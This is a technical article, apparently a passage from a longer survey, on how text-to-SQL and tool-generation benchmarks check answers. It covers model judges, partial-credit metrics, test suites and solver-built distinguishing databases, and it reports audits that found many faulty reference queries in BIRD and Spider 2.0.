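Much therefore depends on the judge in the second stage. On questions that need one endpoint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right tool and argument values 76.3 percent of the time but got full credit on only 49.5 percent. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.8 and 70.4 percent. Naik and colleagues attribute the gaps to models misreading or cutting short a long response, or adding unsupported information. Any correct answers that the judge wrongly rejected would also contribute to the gaps.

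The judge is GPT-OSS-120B, which is also one of the models under test. Naik and colleagues justify the choice by citing earlier studies that found GPT models to be reliable judges and open reasoning models to be competitive with them. In their own study, people rated the quality of the questions, so it doesn't measure how often the judge is wrong.

### How often do model judges agree with people?

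*Taming SQL Complexity*, a 2025 paper from Microsoft, reports such error rates for a related task. The researchers asked GPT-4 whether pairs of SQL queries were equivalent and compared its answers with their own hand labels for 77 pairs, all from Dataverse, Microsoft's business data platform. They used a practical standard called weak equivalence. Two queries meet it if they will most likely give the same results in normal use, or if a trivial edit would make them equivalent.

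GPT-4 recognised 89 percent of the equivalent pairs and 82 percent of the inequivalent ones. It was right 95 percent of the time when it judged two queries equivalent, but only 64 percent of the time when it judged them inequivalent. These percentages correspond to 47 equivalent and 11 inequivalent pairs, so 19 of the 77 pairs seem to be missing, perhaps because repeated runs gave different verdicts. With only 11 inequivalent pairs, one more mistake on them would have lowered the 82 percent to 73.

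A plain comparison of the query text, after some tidying, accepted 55 percent of the equivalent pairs and none of the non-equivalent pairs. A builder could therefore run this comparison first and pay for a model to judge only the pairs it didn't accept.

*Taming SQL Complexity* also reports a test on 160 artificial query pairs, half of them equivalent. The team compared an initial pipeline with one that rewrote nested queries as joins and prompted the model to imagine a small database, work out what each query would return, then change the database and repeat.

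| | Initial pipeline | New pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs rejected (of 80) | 31 | 4 |
| Inequivalent pairs accepted (of 80) | 8 | 13 |

The new pipeline made far fewer mistakes overall but accepted more wrong queries. It also uses a model to predict query results that a database could compute exactly. When the tables are available, a benchmark builder would do better to have the model propose rows on which the two queries might give different results, then run both queries on them.

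Both tests used GPT-4 models that are now old, and current models probably make fewer mistakes. But part of the disagreement will remain, because people also have to decide whether an extra column or a different treatment of ties matters.

### Partial credit

Instead of choosing between pass and fail, a grader can measure how much of the answer is right. *SQLMorph*, released by researchers at Polytechnique Montréal in September 2026, provides two such measures. Execution precision is the share of the cells returned by the model that are correct, and execution recall is the share of the cells in the reference answer that the model found:

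$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{matched cells}}{\text{predicted cells}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{matched cells}}{\text{reference cells}}$$

Their harmonic mean, F1, combines the two and is high only if both are.

Take the question "What are the names and enrolments of Alameda's charter schools?" The reference answer has two rows, Ash with 400 and Cedar with 650, so it has four cells. Here is how various wrong or unusual results score if extra columns count against the model:

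| The model's result | Matched cells | Predicted cells | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash only | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Ash, Cedar and Dale (no county condition) | 4 | 6 | 67% | 100% | 80% |
| Ash and Cedar, with an added county column | 4 | 6 | 67% | 100% | 80% |
| The whole school table | 4 | 25 | 16% | 100% | 28% |

All four results score zero on execution accuracy. The new measures distinguish a query that returns too little from one that returns too much, and they penalise returning the whole table, which a containment check would accept. But they give 80 percent both to a query with no county condition and to one that adds a harmless column. If the grader chooses to ignore extra columns, the query with the harmless column scores 100 percent and the other stays at 80.

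The grader also needs rules for matching columns and rows. Columns can match by exact name or by similar names and contents, which helps when a query renames a column. Rows normally have to match in full. A looser setting gives credit for single cells, so if the correct answer is Cedar with 650 pupils, a query that returns Birch with 650 still gets credit for the number.

To test the measures, the team introduced one error at a time into BIRD's reference queries. Doubling the number of rows a query could return left recall at 100 percent and reduced precision by 76 points. Halving it reduced recall by about 60 points and barely affected precision. Replacing one calculation with another, such as a sum with an average, reduced both to zero. Partial credit makes little difference on the many questions whose answer is a single number, because a model that answers 3 instead of 2 gets no credit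 under any of these settings.

The team also applied the measures to 410 BIRD questions that three older systems (CHESS, DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL) had all failed. One question asks for the names of certain schools and "the full street address". The reference query returns only the name and the street. MAC-SQL also returned the city and postcode, which a full address arguably needs. It therefore got no credit under execution accuracy, but its recall was 100 percent and its precision was 50 percent.

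The researchers say that their measures leave the order of the three systems unchanged, but this depends on the settings. When columns were matched by name, CHESS and DIN-SQL had almost the same F1 on the 410 questions, about 18.4 percent. When columns were matched by similarity, DIN-SQL scored 17.2 percent and CHESS 15.1 percent. A graded score still needs a rule for comparing results, and that rule has more settings than the one for a yes-or-no check.

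Lageweg and colleagues give partial credit for the data a query selects instead of the result it returns. Their program lists the columns and category codes the query uses and computes an F1 score against those in the reference query. GPT-6 scored 0.87 on the English questions when given the right tables, compared with 10 percent under the lenient rule. The choice of output columns does not affect this measure, but the measure also does not assess what the query does with the data. Of the queries that ran and scored perfectly, 24 percent did not return exactly the expected numbers.

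### Strict or lenient?

Two error rates determine what a comparison rule does to a model's score. Let α be the share of correct queries that the rule rejects and β the share of wrong queries that it accepts. If a model is really right on a share s of the questions, its measured score is

$$m = s(1-\alpha) + (1-s)\beta$$

and the rule multiplies the gap between two models by 1 − α − β. With the error rates of the initial Microsoft pipeline (α = 0.39, β = 0.10), models that are right on 60 and 30 percent of questions would score about 41 and 25 percent. With those of the new pipeline (α = 0.05, β = 0.16), they would score about 64 and 40 percent. The new pipeline shows the difference between them more clearly, although it accepts more wrong queries.

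For admitting items, the ratio of β to 1 − α matters more, because it determines what share of the kept items are wrong. Suppose 80 percent of the candidates are right. The initial pipeline would keep 51 percent of all candidates, and 3.9 percent of the kept ones would be wrong. The new one would keep 79 percent, with 4.1 percent wrong. The share of wrong items barely rises because the new pipeline, though more lenient, also accepts many more of the correct candidates. A containment check has a worse trade-off if the generator's usual mistake is to omit a condition, because it accepts nearly every candidate with that mistake.

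The formula assumes that both error rates are the same for every model, which is often false. Pourreza and Rafiei examined 102 Spider questions that two systems both failed, without knowing which system wrote which query. They judged 81.6 percent of the queries from DIN-SQL, which uses GPT-4, correct, but only 25.5 percent of those from a smaller model trained on Spider's own examples. (Their introduction gives the first figure as 87 percent.) Counting these queries as correct would add about 8 points to DIN-SQL's score on the development set and 2.5 points to the other system's.

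Pourreza and Rafiei also built DIN-SQL, so independent reviewers might have been less generous. The direction of their result is still plausible, because a model trained on a benchmark's examples learns its conventions for columns and ties, and so scores higher under a strict comparison rule. Some of these failures came from ambiguous questions or faulty reference queries, which a better comparison rule cannot fix.

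A builder can find out how much the rule matters by grading the same queries strictly and leniently, then reading the ones where the two grades differ. Hassanzadeh and colleagues' toolkit can list, for instance, every query that fails on execution accuracy but that a model judge marks correct. If most of these queries are right, the strict rule is too strict for that benchmark, and the builder can see from them which conventions to relax.

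## How often does a wrong query or tool return the right answer?

On the school table from the introduction, the answer to "How many charter schools are in Alameda?" is 2. A model that takes "charter" to mean "large" might write:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM school
WHERE county = 'Alameda' AND enrolment > 400
```

Birch and Cedar each have 650 pupils, so this query returns 2 as well. No comparison rule can reject it, because the two results really are identical. Only different data can expose the mistake, and adding just any school won't do:

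| School added to Alameda | Reference query | Wrong query | Mistake exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 200 pupils | 3 | 2 | yes |
| Charter, 500 pupils | 3 | 3 | no |
| Not charter, 500 pupils | 2 | 3 | yes |
| Not charter, 200 pupils | 2 | 2 | no |

To expose the mistake, the new school has to meet exactly one of the two conditions. Adding a thousand more schools in Fresno would make the table much bigger but leave the mistake hidden.

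### Testing a tool on several inputs

Generated tools can match by accident too. Suppose a model writes the endpoint `count_schools(county, charter)`, but its code ignores the second argument and always counts charter schools. On the original table it behaves as follows:

| Call | Right answer | Endpoint returns |
|---|---|---|
| Alameda, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Alameda, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Fresno, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fresno, 0 | 1 | 1 |

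A builder who tests only the call that answers the original question will keep this endpoint. Only the call (Alameda, 0) reveals the fault. The endpoint also passes (Fresno, 0), even though both arguments differ from the original call, because Fresno has one charter school, Dale, and one other school, Elm.

To check whether an endpoint uses an argument, a builder needs two calls that differ only in that argument and have different right answers. An endpoint that ignores the argument returns the same answer to both, so it must fail at least one. The calls (Alameda, 1) and (Alameda, 0) test the charter argument, and (Alameda, 1) and (Fresno, 1) test the county, so three calls are enough to catch any endpoint that ignores either argument. The two Fresno calls can't be used together to test the charter argument because the right answer to both is 1.

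A program can easily get the right answers for the extra calls by parsing the reference query, replacing 'Alameda' and 1 with new values, and running it again. Nearly every endpoint in Live API-Bench serves a single question, so this would have allowed several comparisons per endpoint instead of one.

Even three calls can miss errors. An endpoint that leaves out schools with a missing enrolment gets all three right, because the only such school, Elm, appears only in (Fresno, 0). A good set of tests, like the data a builder tests queries on, has to be designed around the mistakes a generator is likely to make.

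### Distilled test suites

Zhong and colleagues started from a list of likely mistakes when they made test suites for Spider in 2020. A program takes each reference query and changes one thing at a time, such as raising a number by one, replacing a string, swapping a comparison operator or a column, or deleting a condition. This gives an average of 94 near misses per query. Each has only one change because two changes can cancel out, as when `> 649` becomes `>= 650`.

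The program then fills the tables with random data. It fills each table before any table that refers to it, so that every reference points to a real row. It draws numbers from the whole 64-bit range, roughly nine quintillion in either direction from zero. Such numbers would almost never distinguish `enrolment > 400` from `enrolment > 401`, so the program also includes the values in the query and others close to them.

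Most of these databases are redundant. The program goes through them in turn and keeps one only if it separates the reference query from a near miss that the databases already kept do not. Here is how this could go for the question about Alameda's charter schools, with four near misses and four small databases:

| Random database | Reference | No charter condition | No county condition | `charter = 0` | `charter >= 1` | Kept? |
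|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One charter school in Alameda | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| A charter and a non-charter school in Alameda, a charter school in Fresno | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| One charter school in Fresno | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| One school in Alameda with a 7 in the charter column | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |

The third database distinguishes only the query without a county condition from the reference query. The second database already does this, so the third is dropped. The remaining three databases form the distilled test suite. A model's query passes only if it returns the same result as the reference query on all three.

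The query about large schools isn't among the near misses, but the suite would probably catch it. If random enrolments fall above and below 400 equally often, the query has a one in two chance of matching the reference on each kept database and a one in eight chance of matching on all three.

Zhong and colleagues needed about a week on 16 processors to generate and sift their 1,000 databases per layout. A single database failed to distinguish 5 percent of the near misses from the correct query. Adding databases reduced that share to less than 1 percent, with no further drop after about 600. Some of the remaining near misses were actually correct. For example, "groups with more than one row" and "groups whose number of rows is not one" mean the same thing, because a group always has at least one row.

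They also read 100 model predictions on which the suite and Spider's older clause-matching metric disagreed, and found the suite right every time. This is good evidence against the older metric, but the check could not find wrong queries that both methods accept, because it covered only disagreements.

The 5 percent figure applies to mistakes that a program made by editing the reference query. Models also write queries with a completely different structure. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the top-rated football players. The reference query returns every player for whom no higher rating exists, while the wrong query sorts by rating and takes the first row. The queries return different results only when players tie for first place. Random 64-bit numbers practically never tie, and this question contains no number to mix in with them.

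Their tool, ParSEval, is designed to create such cases. It breaks a query into the steps a database would carry out, such as filtering, joining and grouping, and lists the possible outcomes of each step. A condition can be true or false for a row, a row may or may not have a match in a join, and a group can have one row or several. The tool then generates data in which each outcome occurs at least once.

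### Searching for a distinguishing database

Instead of generating rows at random, a solver can work out which rows would make two queries give different results. An SMT solver is a program that takes a set of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. In *VeriEQL*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2024) translate the statement "these two queries give different results" into such conditions. SpotIt, which Klopfenstein and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, builds on VeriEQL to check the queries that text-to-SQL systems write.

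Klopfenstein and colleagues explain the method with a table R that has a whole-number column, id, and these two queries:

```sql
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2
```

Suppose the table has one row, and let x be the unknown id in it. The first query returns the row if x > 1, and the second returns it if x > 2. The results differ if exactly one of the queries returns the row:

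$$(x > 1 \land x \le 2) \;\lor\; (x \le 1 \land x > 2)$$

The only whole number that satisfies the first half is x = 2, and no number satisfies the second half. The solver therefore outputs a distinguishing database with one row, whose id is 2. The first query returns that row and the second returns nothing. If the second query had been `id >= 2`, the solver would have found no solution, which would prove that the two queries agree on every table with at most one row.

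To handle real queries, VeriEQL marks each unknown row as present or absent, so one set of conditions also covers smaller tables and rows that a WHERE clause removes. For a join, it pairs every row of one table with every row of the other and marks the pairs that don't match as deleted. The database's own rules, such as the rule that no two schools may share an id, become further conditions that the solver must satisfy. He et al. tested the tool on 24,455 pairs of queries, most of them from LeetCode, a programming-exercise website. It settled 77 percent of the pairs, compared with under 2 percent for the best earlier tool of this kind.

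For the query about large schools, a single row for a charter school in Alameda with 400 pupils or fewer is enough to distinguish the two queries. Differences over ties need two rows, because LIMIT 1 can't leave anything out of a one-row table. SpotIt therefore starts with one row per table and goes up to five, with a limit of 600 seconds of computing time for each search. When the solver produces a database, SpotIt runs both queries on it in SQLite to confirm that the results differ. SpotIt took less than four seconds on average to find a distinguishing database when one existed.

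Because the search starts with the smallest tables, a person can easily see what went wrong. One BIRD question asks for the college of a student named Katy whose record links to a particular major. One system's query checked the name but not the major, and still passed on BIRD's data. SpotIt's database contains a Katy with a different major.

The same approach could work for tools. If an endpoint wraps a SQL query, the solver can treat its argument values as unknowns along with the rows. For the endpoint that ignores its charter argument, the solver could find the call (Alameda, 0) and a table with one non-charter school in Alameda. The right count is 1, but the endpoint would return 0.

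### What a bounded search proves

A confirmed distinguishing database proves that two queries are not equivalent, because they return different results on it. If the search finds no such database, this shows only that the queries agree on all databases with up to five rows per table. For example, a query for counties with more than five schools and one for counties with more than six both return nothing on a table of five rows. The search therefore reports no difference, although only the first query would return a county with exactly six schools.

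In practice, small tables expose most differences between queries, and Klopfenstein and colleagues found few new ones after allowing three rows per table. But *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*, a paper from October 2026, cautions that a limited search, even with a solver, doesn't guarantee that two queries agree on databases of every size.

The solver also has to support the SQL features a query uses. VeriEQL originally stored a date as one number, which is enough for comparing dates but not for extracting a year. SpotIt stores the year, month and day separately and adds the rules for month lengths and leap years. This change and similar support for text raised the share of queries SpotIt could translate from 84–87 percent to 94–97 percent, depending on which system wrote the queries.

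The solver still doesn't support window functions such as RANK, which number the rows of a result, or recursive queries, which build on their own output. It only approximates sorting followed by LIMIT. For a BIRD question about who wrote the most viewed post, the solver produced a database in which every view count was missing. It predicted that the two queries would return different authors, but SQLite sorted the rows differently and the results did not differ as predicted. Running the queries catches such false alarms but can't recover a real difference that the approximation hides.

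When SpotIt can't translate a query or runs out of time, it leaves the query marked as correct, so its scores are still upper limits on how often a system's queries agree with the references.

### Measured rates on BIRD

Klopfenstein and colleagues obtained the queries that ten leading systems had written for 1,533 of BIRD's development questions. They ran SpotIt on every query that had passed BIRD's own test. They also reused each distinguishing database they found, testing the other systems' queries for the same question on it. The six systems at the top of the original ranking scored as follows:

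| System | BIRD's own test | Rank | After SpotIt | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL (32B) | 71.3% | 1 | 57.8% | 4 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% | 2 | 59.1% | 1 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% | 3 | 55.0% | 6 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% | 4 | 59.0% | 2 |
| CSC-SQL (7B) | 69.2% | 5 | 58.0% | 3 |
| RSL-SQL | 67.7% | 6 | 55.8% | 5 |

Accuracy fell by 10.2 to 14.3 percentage points across all ten systems, according to the paper's results table, or by 9.8 to 13.5 without the reused databases. (The paper's introduction gives 11.3 to 14.2.) The four lowest systems kept their places. The order of the top five changed, partly because they had started within about two points of each other and partly because some fell further than others. Alpha-SQL lost four points more than GenaSQL-1, which had started level with it.

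Of the 1,094 CSC-SQL (32B) queries that had passed, 207 (19 percent) differed from the reference. Some of these may still be correct, because the reference query itself may be wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues read 50 of the differing queries and blamed the system for only 26 percent of them. If that rate holds for all 207, about 5 percent of the system's passes were wrong queries that matched by accident. With a sample of 50, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 7.5 percent, not counting any wrong queries that SpotIt missed.

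Chen and colleagues checked by hand the 1,534 queries that an older system, DAIL-SQL, wrote for BIRD's development questions. They labelled 979 as not equivalent to the reference. Of these, 180 (18 percent) still passed on BIRD's own databases, and they made up close to a quarter of all passes. Non-equivalent queries were a smaller share of passes for the systems in SpotIt's study, as one would expect from systems that make fewer mistakes. Here too, some queries may have been labelled non-equivalent because the reference was wrong.

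One of the 180 checked for single amounts above 100,000, whereas the reference query summed the amounts for each id and checked for totals above 100,000. The two give different results only if several smaller amounts add up to more than the limit, and BIRD's data contained no such case that affected the answer.

ParSEval also generated test databases from the reference queries, without using DAIL-SQL's queries. Only 41 non-equivalent queries passed on these databases. The databases take up 88 megabytes, compared with 1.7 gigabytes for BIRD's, and checking all the queries took 45 seconds instead of 193. Most of BIRD's rows do not help tell right queries from wrong ones, although they make the task more realistic for the model.

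The 979 hand labels also allow a comparison of methods. Each had up to 360 seconds per pair and could use both queries:

| Method | Non-equivalent pairs found | Average time per pair |
|---|---|---|
| SQLSolver (attempts a full proof of equivalence) | 27.9% | 57 seconds |
| VeriEQL (bounded search) | 46.2% | 97 seconds |
| Random databases, as in the distilled test suites | 76.3% | 167 seconds |
| ParSEval | 91.0% | 8 seconds |

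The solvers did badly mainly because they couldn't handle the SQL. VeriEQL could process only 1 of the 154 queries that convert values between types, such as text to numbers. SpotIt adds support for such conversions, so it would presumably have done better than the original VeriEQL. The random method can handle unusual SQL because it just runs the queries, but it had only six minutes here, far less than the week Zhong and colleagues gave it. Chen and colleagues both built the winning tool and wrote the labels, but its lead is large enough that generous labelling is unlikely to explain the result.

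ParSEval missed some cases that a solver handles well. It did not vary the number of missing values, so it couldn't distinguish a query that counts the ids of chemical bonds from one that counts their types. The two counts differ when a bond has no recorded type. A benchmark builder with enough computing time could run both kinds of tool and reject a query if either finds a difference.

### Would such a database ever exist?

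The fourth random database for the Alameda question had a 7 in the charter column. That value makes `charter = 1` and `charter >= 1` return different results, but a real charter column contains only 0 and 1, so the two queries would give the same answer on real data. SpotIt's databases can contain even stranger values, such as an account type of "2147483648". A system's developers could fairly object to losing points over data that will never occur.

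Strange values don't always matter. In the Katy example, the solver could fill every other column with nonsense, and dropping the condition would still be a mistake. The objection holds only if the two queries agree on all plausible data.

*SpotIt+* (Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a follow-up tool of the same name, which infers from a benchmark's data which values are plausible. A program looks for five kinds of regularity: the range of a number, a short list of allowed values, columns with no missing values, columns that determine another column (as a country code determines the country's name), and pairs of numbers in which the first is never larger than the second. These regularities then constrain the solver.

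Rules drawn from the observed data can rule out too much if they are applied literally. One BIRD question is about districts where the average income is more than 8,000 but no more than 9,000. A system correctly wrote `> 8000`, while the reference query used BETWEEN, which includes 8,000. The two queries differ only for a district at exactly 8,000. The lowest value in BIRD's data is 8,110, so a rule that incomes must stay within the observed range would hide the difference. SpotIt+ therefore uses GPT-5.1 to judge whether each rule would hold outside the sample and to widen ranges that are too narrow. For BIRD's 11 databases, this cut 6,264 candidate rules to 1,916. With these rules, the solver still found a district at 8,000, but it now placed the district in Prague and used real account types.

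Accuracy on the same ten systems fell by 6.1 to 8.8 points under the new rules, compared with 8.7 to 12.5 points when the 2026 tool ran without them. So about 30 percent of the differences depended on data that the rules exclude. GenaSQL-2 stayed in first place, narrowly ahead of CSC-SQL (32B).

Many of the excluded cases involve missing values. To find a football team's average build-up speed, one system used AVG, while the reference query divided the total by the number of rows. This is the same choice that gave 300 or 150 for Fresno's schools. No speed is missing from BIRD's football data, so SpotIt+ treats the two queries as equivalent. But GPT-5.1 classified a racing driver's nationality as possibly missing, although every driver in the data has one, so the solver could still use a missing nationality to show that two queries differ. Both results are reasonable, but they are guesses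 about future data, and another model might have given different ones.

*ParSEval*, a second paper by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), leaves such decisions to the user. Its interface can compare a system's score with and without an assumption, such as that every school has a recorded name. In the paper's example, the reference query counts the schools in a county by name and the system counts them by id. The results differ only if a school has no recorded name, in which case the system's count is arguably better.

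Another way to get plausible data is to change real rows slightly. *SQLoom* (2026) describes a generator that copies part of a database, then duplicates rows under new ids, moves values to the boundaries in the queries, or adds rows to linked tables. It keeps the altered copy only if it obeys the database's rules and the two queries return different results on it. For the query about large schools, duplicating Ash is enough, because a second charter school in Alameda with 400 pupils raises the reference answer to 3 while the wrong query still returns 2.

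## What happens when the reference query is itself wrong?

A distinguishing database proves that two queries differ, but it doesn't show which one is right. Klopfenstein and colleagues read 50 such differences. About a quarter came from errors by the text-to-SQL system, 10 percent from ambiguous questions, and the rest, nearly two thirds, from faulty reference queries in BIRD.

One of BIRD's questions asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain antibody. Normal results appear in the data as `-` or `+-`, so the query should exclude both. The reference query uses the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, but SQLite treats the text `'+-'` on its own as false, so the condition excludes only `-`. The faulty query and a correct one both return 28 August 1989 on BIRD's data, so comparing their results would not reveal the error.

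All ten systems in the study disagreed with this reference. On 36 questions, every system passed BIRD's test but differed from the reference query. Klopfenstein and colleagues read these questions and found 31 faulty references, 3 ambiguous questions and 2 cases in which the systems were wrong. A builder with several models can therefore use unanimous disagreement to decide which references to reread first.

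Failures are harder to interpret on BIRD's own data. On each of 294 questions, the top-ranked system and at least eight of the other nine failed. If most of those questions have faulty references, no system could score much above 80 percent on the development set. Klopfenstein and colleagues offer this as speculation, and difficult questions would produce the same pattern.

### An agent that checks the reference

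Jin, Choi and colleagues at the University of Illinois (2026) searched directly for faulty reference queries in two benchmarks in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. BIRD Mini-Dev has 500 questions selected from BIRD's development set, or 498 without two duplicates. Spider 2.0-Snow has 547 questions about databases on the cloud platform Snowflake, and its developers have published reference queries for 121 of them.

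The audit began with a reviewing agent called SAR-Agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3 model. The agent gets the question, any accompanying hint, the reference query and a description of the tables. It writes a small query to test one point, runs it and uses the result to decide what to test next, for up to 30 rounds. It then reports whether the question is ambiguous and whether the reference query is correct. If it finds an error, it also proposes a new query.

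One BIRD question about a trading-card game is "What percentage of cards without power are in French?" The reference query joins the table of cards to a table of translations, then divides the French rows by all the rows. The agent's queries produced these figures:

| What the agent computed | Result |
|---|---|
| Cards without power | 31,053 |
| Rows after joining those cards to their translations | 128,569 |
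| Cards without power that have a French translation | 14,892 |
| Result of the reference query | 12.98% |
| 14,892 as a share of 31,053 | 47.96% |

The join repeats a card for every language it exists in, so the reference query divides by the number of translations instead of the number of cards. The question asks about cards, and 12.98 percent is at best the French share of all translations.

Two of the researchers independently checked each error the agent reported, running their own queries and looking up facts where necessary, and all four discussed any disagreement. They confirmed an error in 228 of the 274 Mini-Dev items the agent had flagged (83 percent) and in 70 of the 79 Spider 2.0-Snow items (89 percent). They then looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases, and added the errors that the company Arcwise had found in Mini-Dev in 2024. In total, 263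 of 498 Mini-Dev items (52.8 percent) and 76 of 121 Spider 2.0-Snow items (62.8 percent) had errors.

The agent missed 23 of the 161 faulty items on Arcwise's list. When the researchers reread the items it had passed, they looked only for mistakes they already knew about, so more errors may remain. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) lists further faulty references in BIRD, including one that returns a card's id instead of its name. The reviewers may also have marked some correct items as faulty, because they read the agent's argument before judging each item, and a confident report can be persuasive.

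The agent cost 44 cents per BIRD item. At that price, a first pass over all 1,534 development questions would cost about $675, though people would still have to check the reports.

### Four kinds of error

Jin and colleagues sorted the errors into four kinds. An item can have more than one.

| Kind of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the question | 77 | 37 |
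| The query does not fit the data | 152 | 44 |
| The domain knowledge is wrong | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 |
| Items with any error | 263 | 76 |

A reviewer can spot a mismatch between question and query without opening the database. One Spider 2.0-Snow question asks for the weather within 5 kilometres of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The reference query puts the latitude first, but Snowflake's point function expects the longitude first, so the query selects weather data from north-western Ukraine. Four other queries end a date range at midnight at the start of the last day, which omits nearly all of that day's data.

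Noticing that a query doesn't fit the data takes some exploration of the database, which may be why this kind of error is the most common. In BIRD's database of Californian schools, the `rtype` column shows whether a row describes a school or a whole district. BIRD's documentation calls the column "unuseful", and at least five reference queries about schools ignore it, so their results can include districts. In the student club database, an event can have several budget rows, but some reference queries don't add them up.

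Wrong domain knowledge often comes from the hints that BIRD supplies with its questions to explain terms and formulas. One question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12, and its hint equates those grades with "K-12". K-12 includes kindergarten, so the reference query ranks the schools by the wrong total. Models under test receive the same hint. A model that follows it passes with the wrong total, while one that tries to exclude kindergarten may fail.

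Ambiguity covers questions with several reasonable readings and questions that do not specify the output. In one of BIRD's medical databases, two tables have a diagnosis column, and a question about the "doctor's diagnosis" could refer to either. For seven Spider 2.0-Snow questions, the reference query removes quotation marks from the values it returns. The questions don't mention this, and a model that leaves the marks in fails.

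### How much the percentages include

Counting ambiguity as an error makes sense for a benchmark that accepts only one answer, but an ambiguous question differs from a wrong query. Excluding every item with an ambiguity label, even those that also have another error, still leaves 185 erroneous items in Mini-Dev (37 percent) and 58 in Spider 2.0-Snow (48 percent).

An error in the query does not always make the reference answer wrong. The faulty antibody condition, for example, still produces the right date on BIRD's data. The share of items with a wrong expected answer must therefore be lower than 52.8 percent, which is the share with a defect.

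Other audits of BIRD have found fewer errors. Arcwise's 161 items are 32 percent of Mini-Dev. Jin and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Niklas Wretblad and colleagues that found errors in 49 percent of the finance questions. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a 15-day review of the development set in which annotators worked individually, checked each other's work and then did a final inspection. They corrected 412 items, or about 27 percent. The largest group needed only a new query, and the most common fault was logic that did not match the question.

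These audits covered different questions, and each team used its own criteria to separate errors from debatable choices. Even the lowest error rate is far too high for a benchmark whose leading systems are often only a point or two apart.

### Effects on scores and rankings

To measure how the errors affect scores, Jin and colleagues drew 100 random items from BIRD's full development set and corrected them with the agent's help. The agent reviewed each item and reported any problems. If an annotator agreed, they revised the item; otherwise, they asked an expert to decide. The revised item then went back to the agent, for up to three rounds.

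The team corrected 48 of the 100 items. They changed 41 queries, 19 questions and 17 hints, and added rows to the database for six items. Given the sample size, the share of the whole development set that needs correction could be between about 38 and 58 percent.

One of the 48 questions asks who had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, so the reference query sorts them alphabetically. The question also doesn't specify which year's race it means or whether to return the driver's name or id. The team rewrote the question to cover all years and ask for the id, and converted the times to numbers in the query. A query that sorted the times as text could still pass on the existing data, so they added a lap of 11:00.365, which is the slowest but comes before "2:00" alphabetically.

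They then ran 16 open-source systems from BIRD's leaderboard on the original and corrected items. Twelve scores rose and four fell, with relative changes from −7 to 31 percent. The table shows seven of the systems, along with their scores when the team repaired only the queries and left everything else as it was:

| System | Original score (rank) | Everything corrected | Only queries corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
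| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1) | 71% (7) | 69% (13) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% (2) | 69% (11) | 71% (7) |
| GSR | 66% (4) | 68% (13) | 75% (3) |
| GenaSQL | 64% (6) | 81% (1) | 75% (3) |
| CHESS | 62% (7) | 81% (1) | 80% (1) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14) | 75% (5) | 70% (10) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% (15) | 52% (16) | 58% (15) |

Correcting one kind of mistake in the reference queries can raise one system's score and lower another's. On the school table, the answer to "How many counties have charter schools?" is 2. `SELECT COUNT(county) FROM school WHERE charter = 1` returns 3 because Alameda has two charter schools and the query counts it twice. `COUNT(DISTINCT county)` fixes this. BIRD's annotators left out DISTINCT in five of the sampled queries where CHESS included it, so CHESS gained five points from the correction. SFT CodeS-15B made the same mistake as the annotators on two of these questions, so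 it lost two points. It is a fine-tuned model and may have picked up the mistake from its training examples.

The corrections raised the average score across the 16 systems from 62.4 to 70.5 percent. On average, they turned 16.4 of a system's fails into passes and 8.0 of its passes into fails. About half of the 48 corrections therefore didn't change a given system's results, which explains how a system could score 73 percent even though nearly half of the items in the sample had errors.

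Repairing only the queries raised the average to 70.4 percent, almost exactly as much as correcting everything. The higher average therefore doesn't depend on counting ambiguity as an error, but the rankings do. GSR came third when only the queries changed and thirteenth when the questions and hints changed too, so the rewording caused its nine-place fall.

Jin and colleagues compared the rankings using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The coefficient between the rankings on the 100 original items and on the full development set was 0.85, so the sample was fairly typical. The coefficient between the rankings on the original and the corrected items was only 0.32.

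Each of the 100 questions counts for one percentage point, and ten of the systems started between 56 and 62 percent, so a few questions could move a system several places in the ranking. With only 16 systems, a coefficient of 0.32 is also compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.7. The corrections may favour systems that write queries the way o3 does, since the annotators were trying to reach agreement with an agent that ran on o3. CHESS's lead is probably the most reliable result, because it came first, or tied for first, under all four correction methods the team tried.

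### What the benchmarks' developers have changed

Both benchmarks have changed since the audit. The Spider 2.0 team had already tried once to fix its questions before the audit. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* reports that the team updated them on 13 July 2025 to resolve ambiguities. Of the 121 questions that Jin and colleagues could check, 71 had changed. The number with errors fell only from 80 (66.1 percent) to 76 (62.8 percent), and the update introduced new errors in six questions that already had others.

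One of those six asks what percentage of motorcycle deaths involved riders with and without helmets. The update added a formula that divides the number of deaths by the number of collisions. That is a different quantity, and it could exceed 100 percent if some collisions killed more than one rider.

XLANG Lab repaired its evaluation scripts on 29 October 2025 and rescored the affected systems. According to Jin and colleagues, who had audited the August version of the reference queries, it updated those queries on the same day. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* points to two further problems: differences between database engines, and data drift, where the data changes after a builder saves the reference answers.

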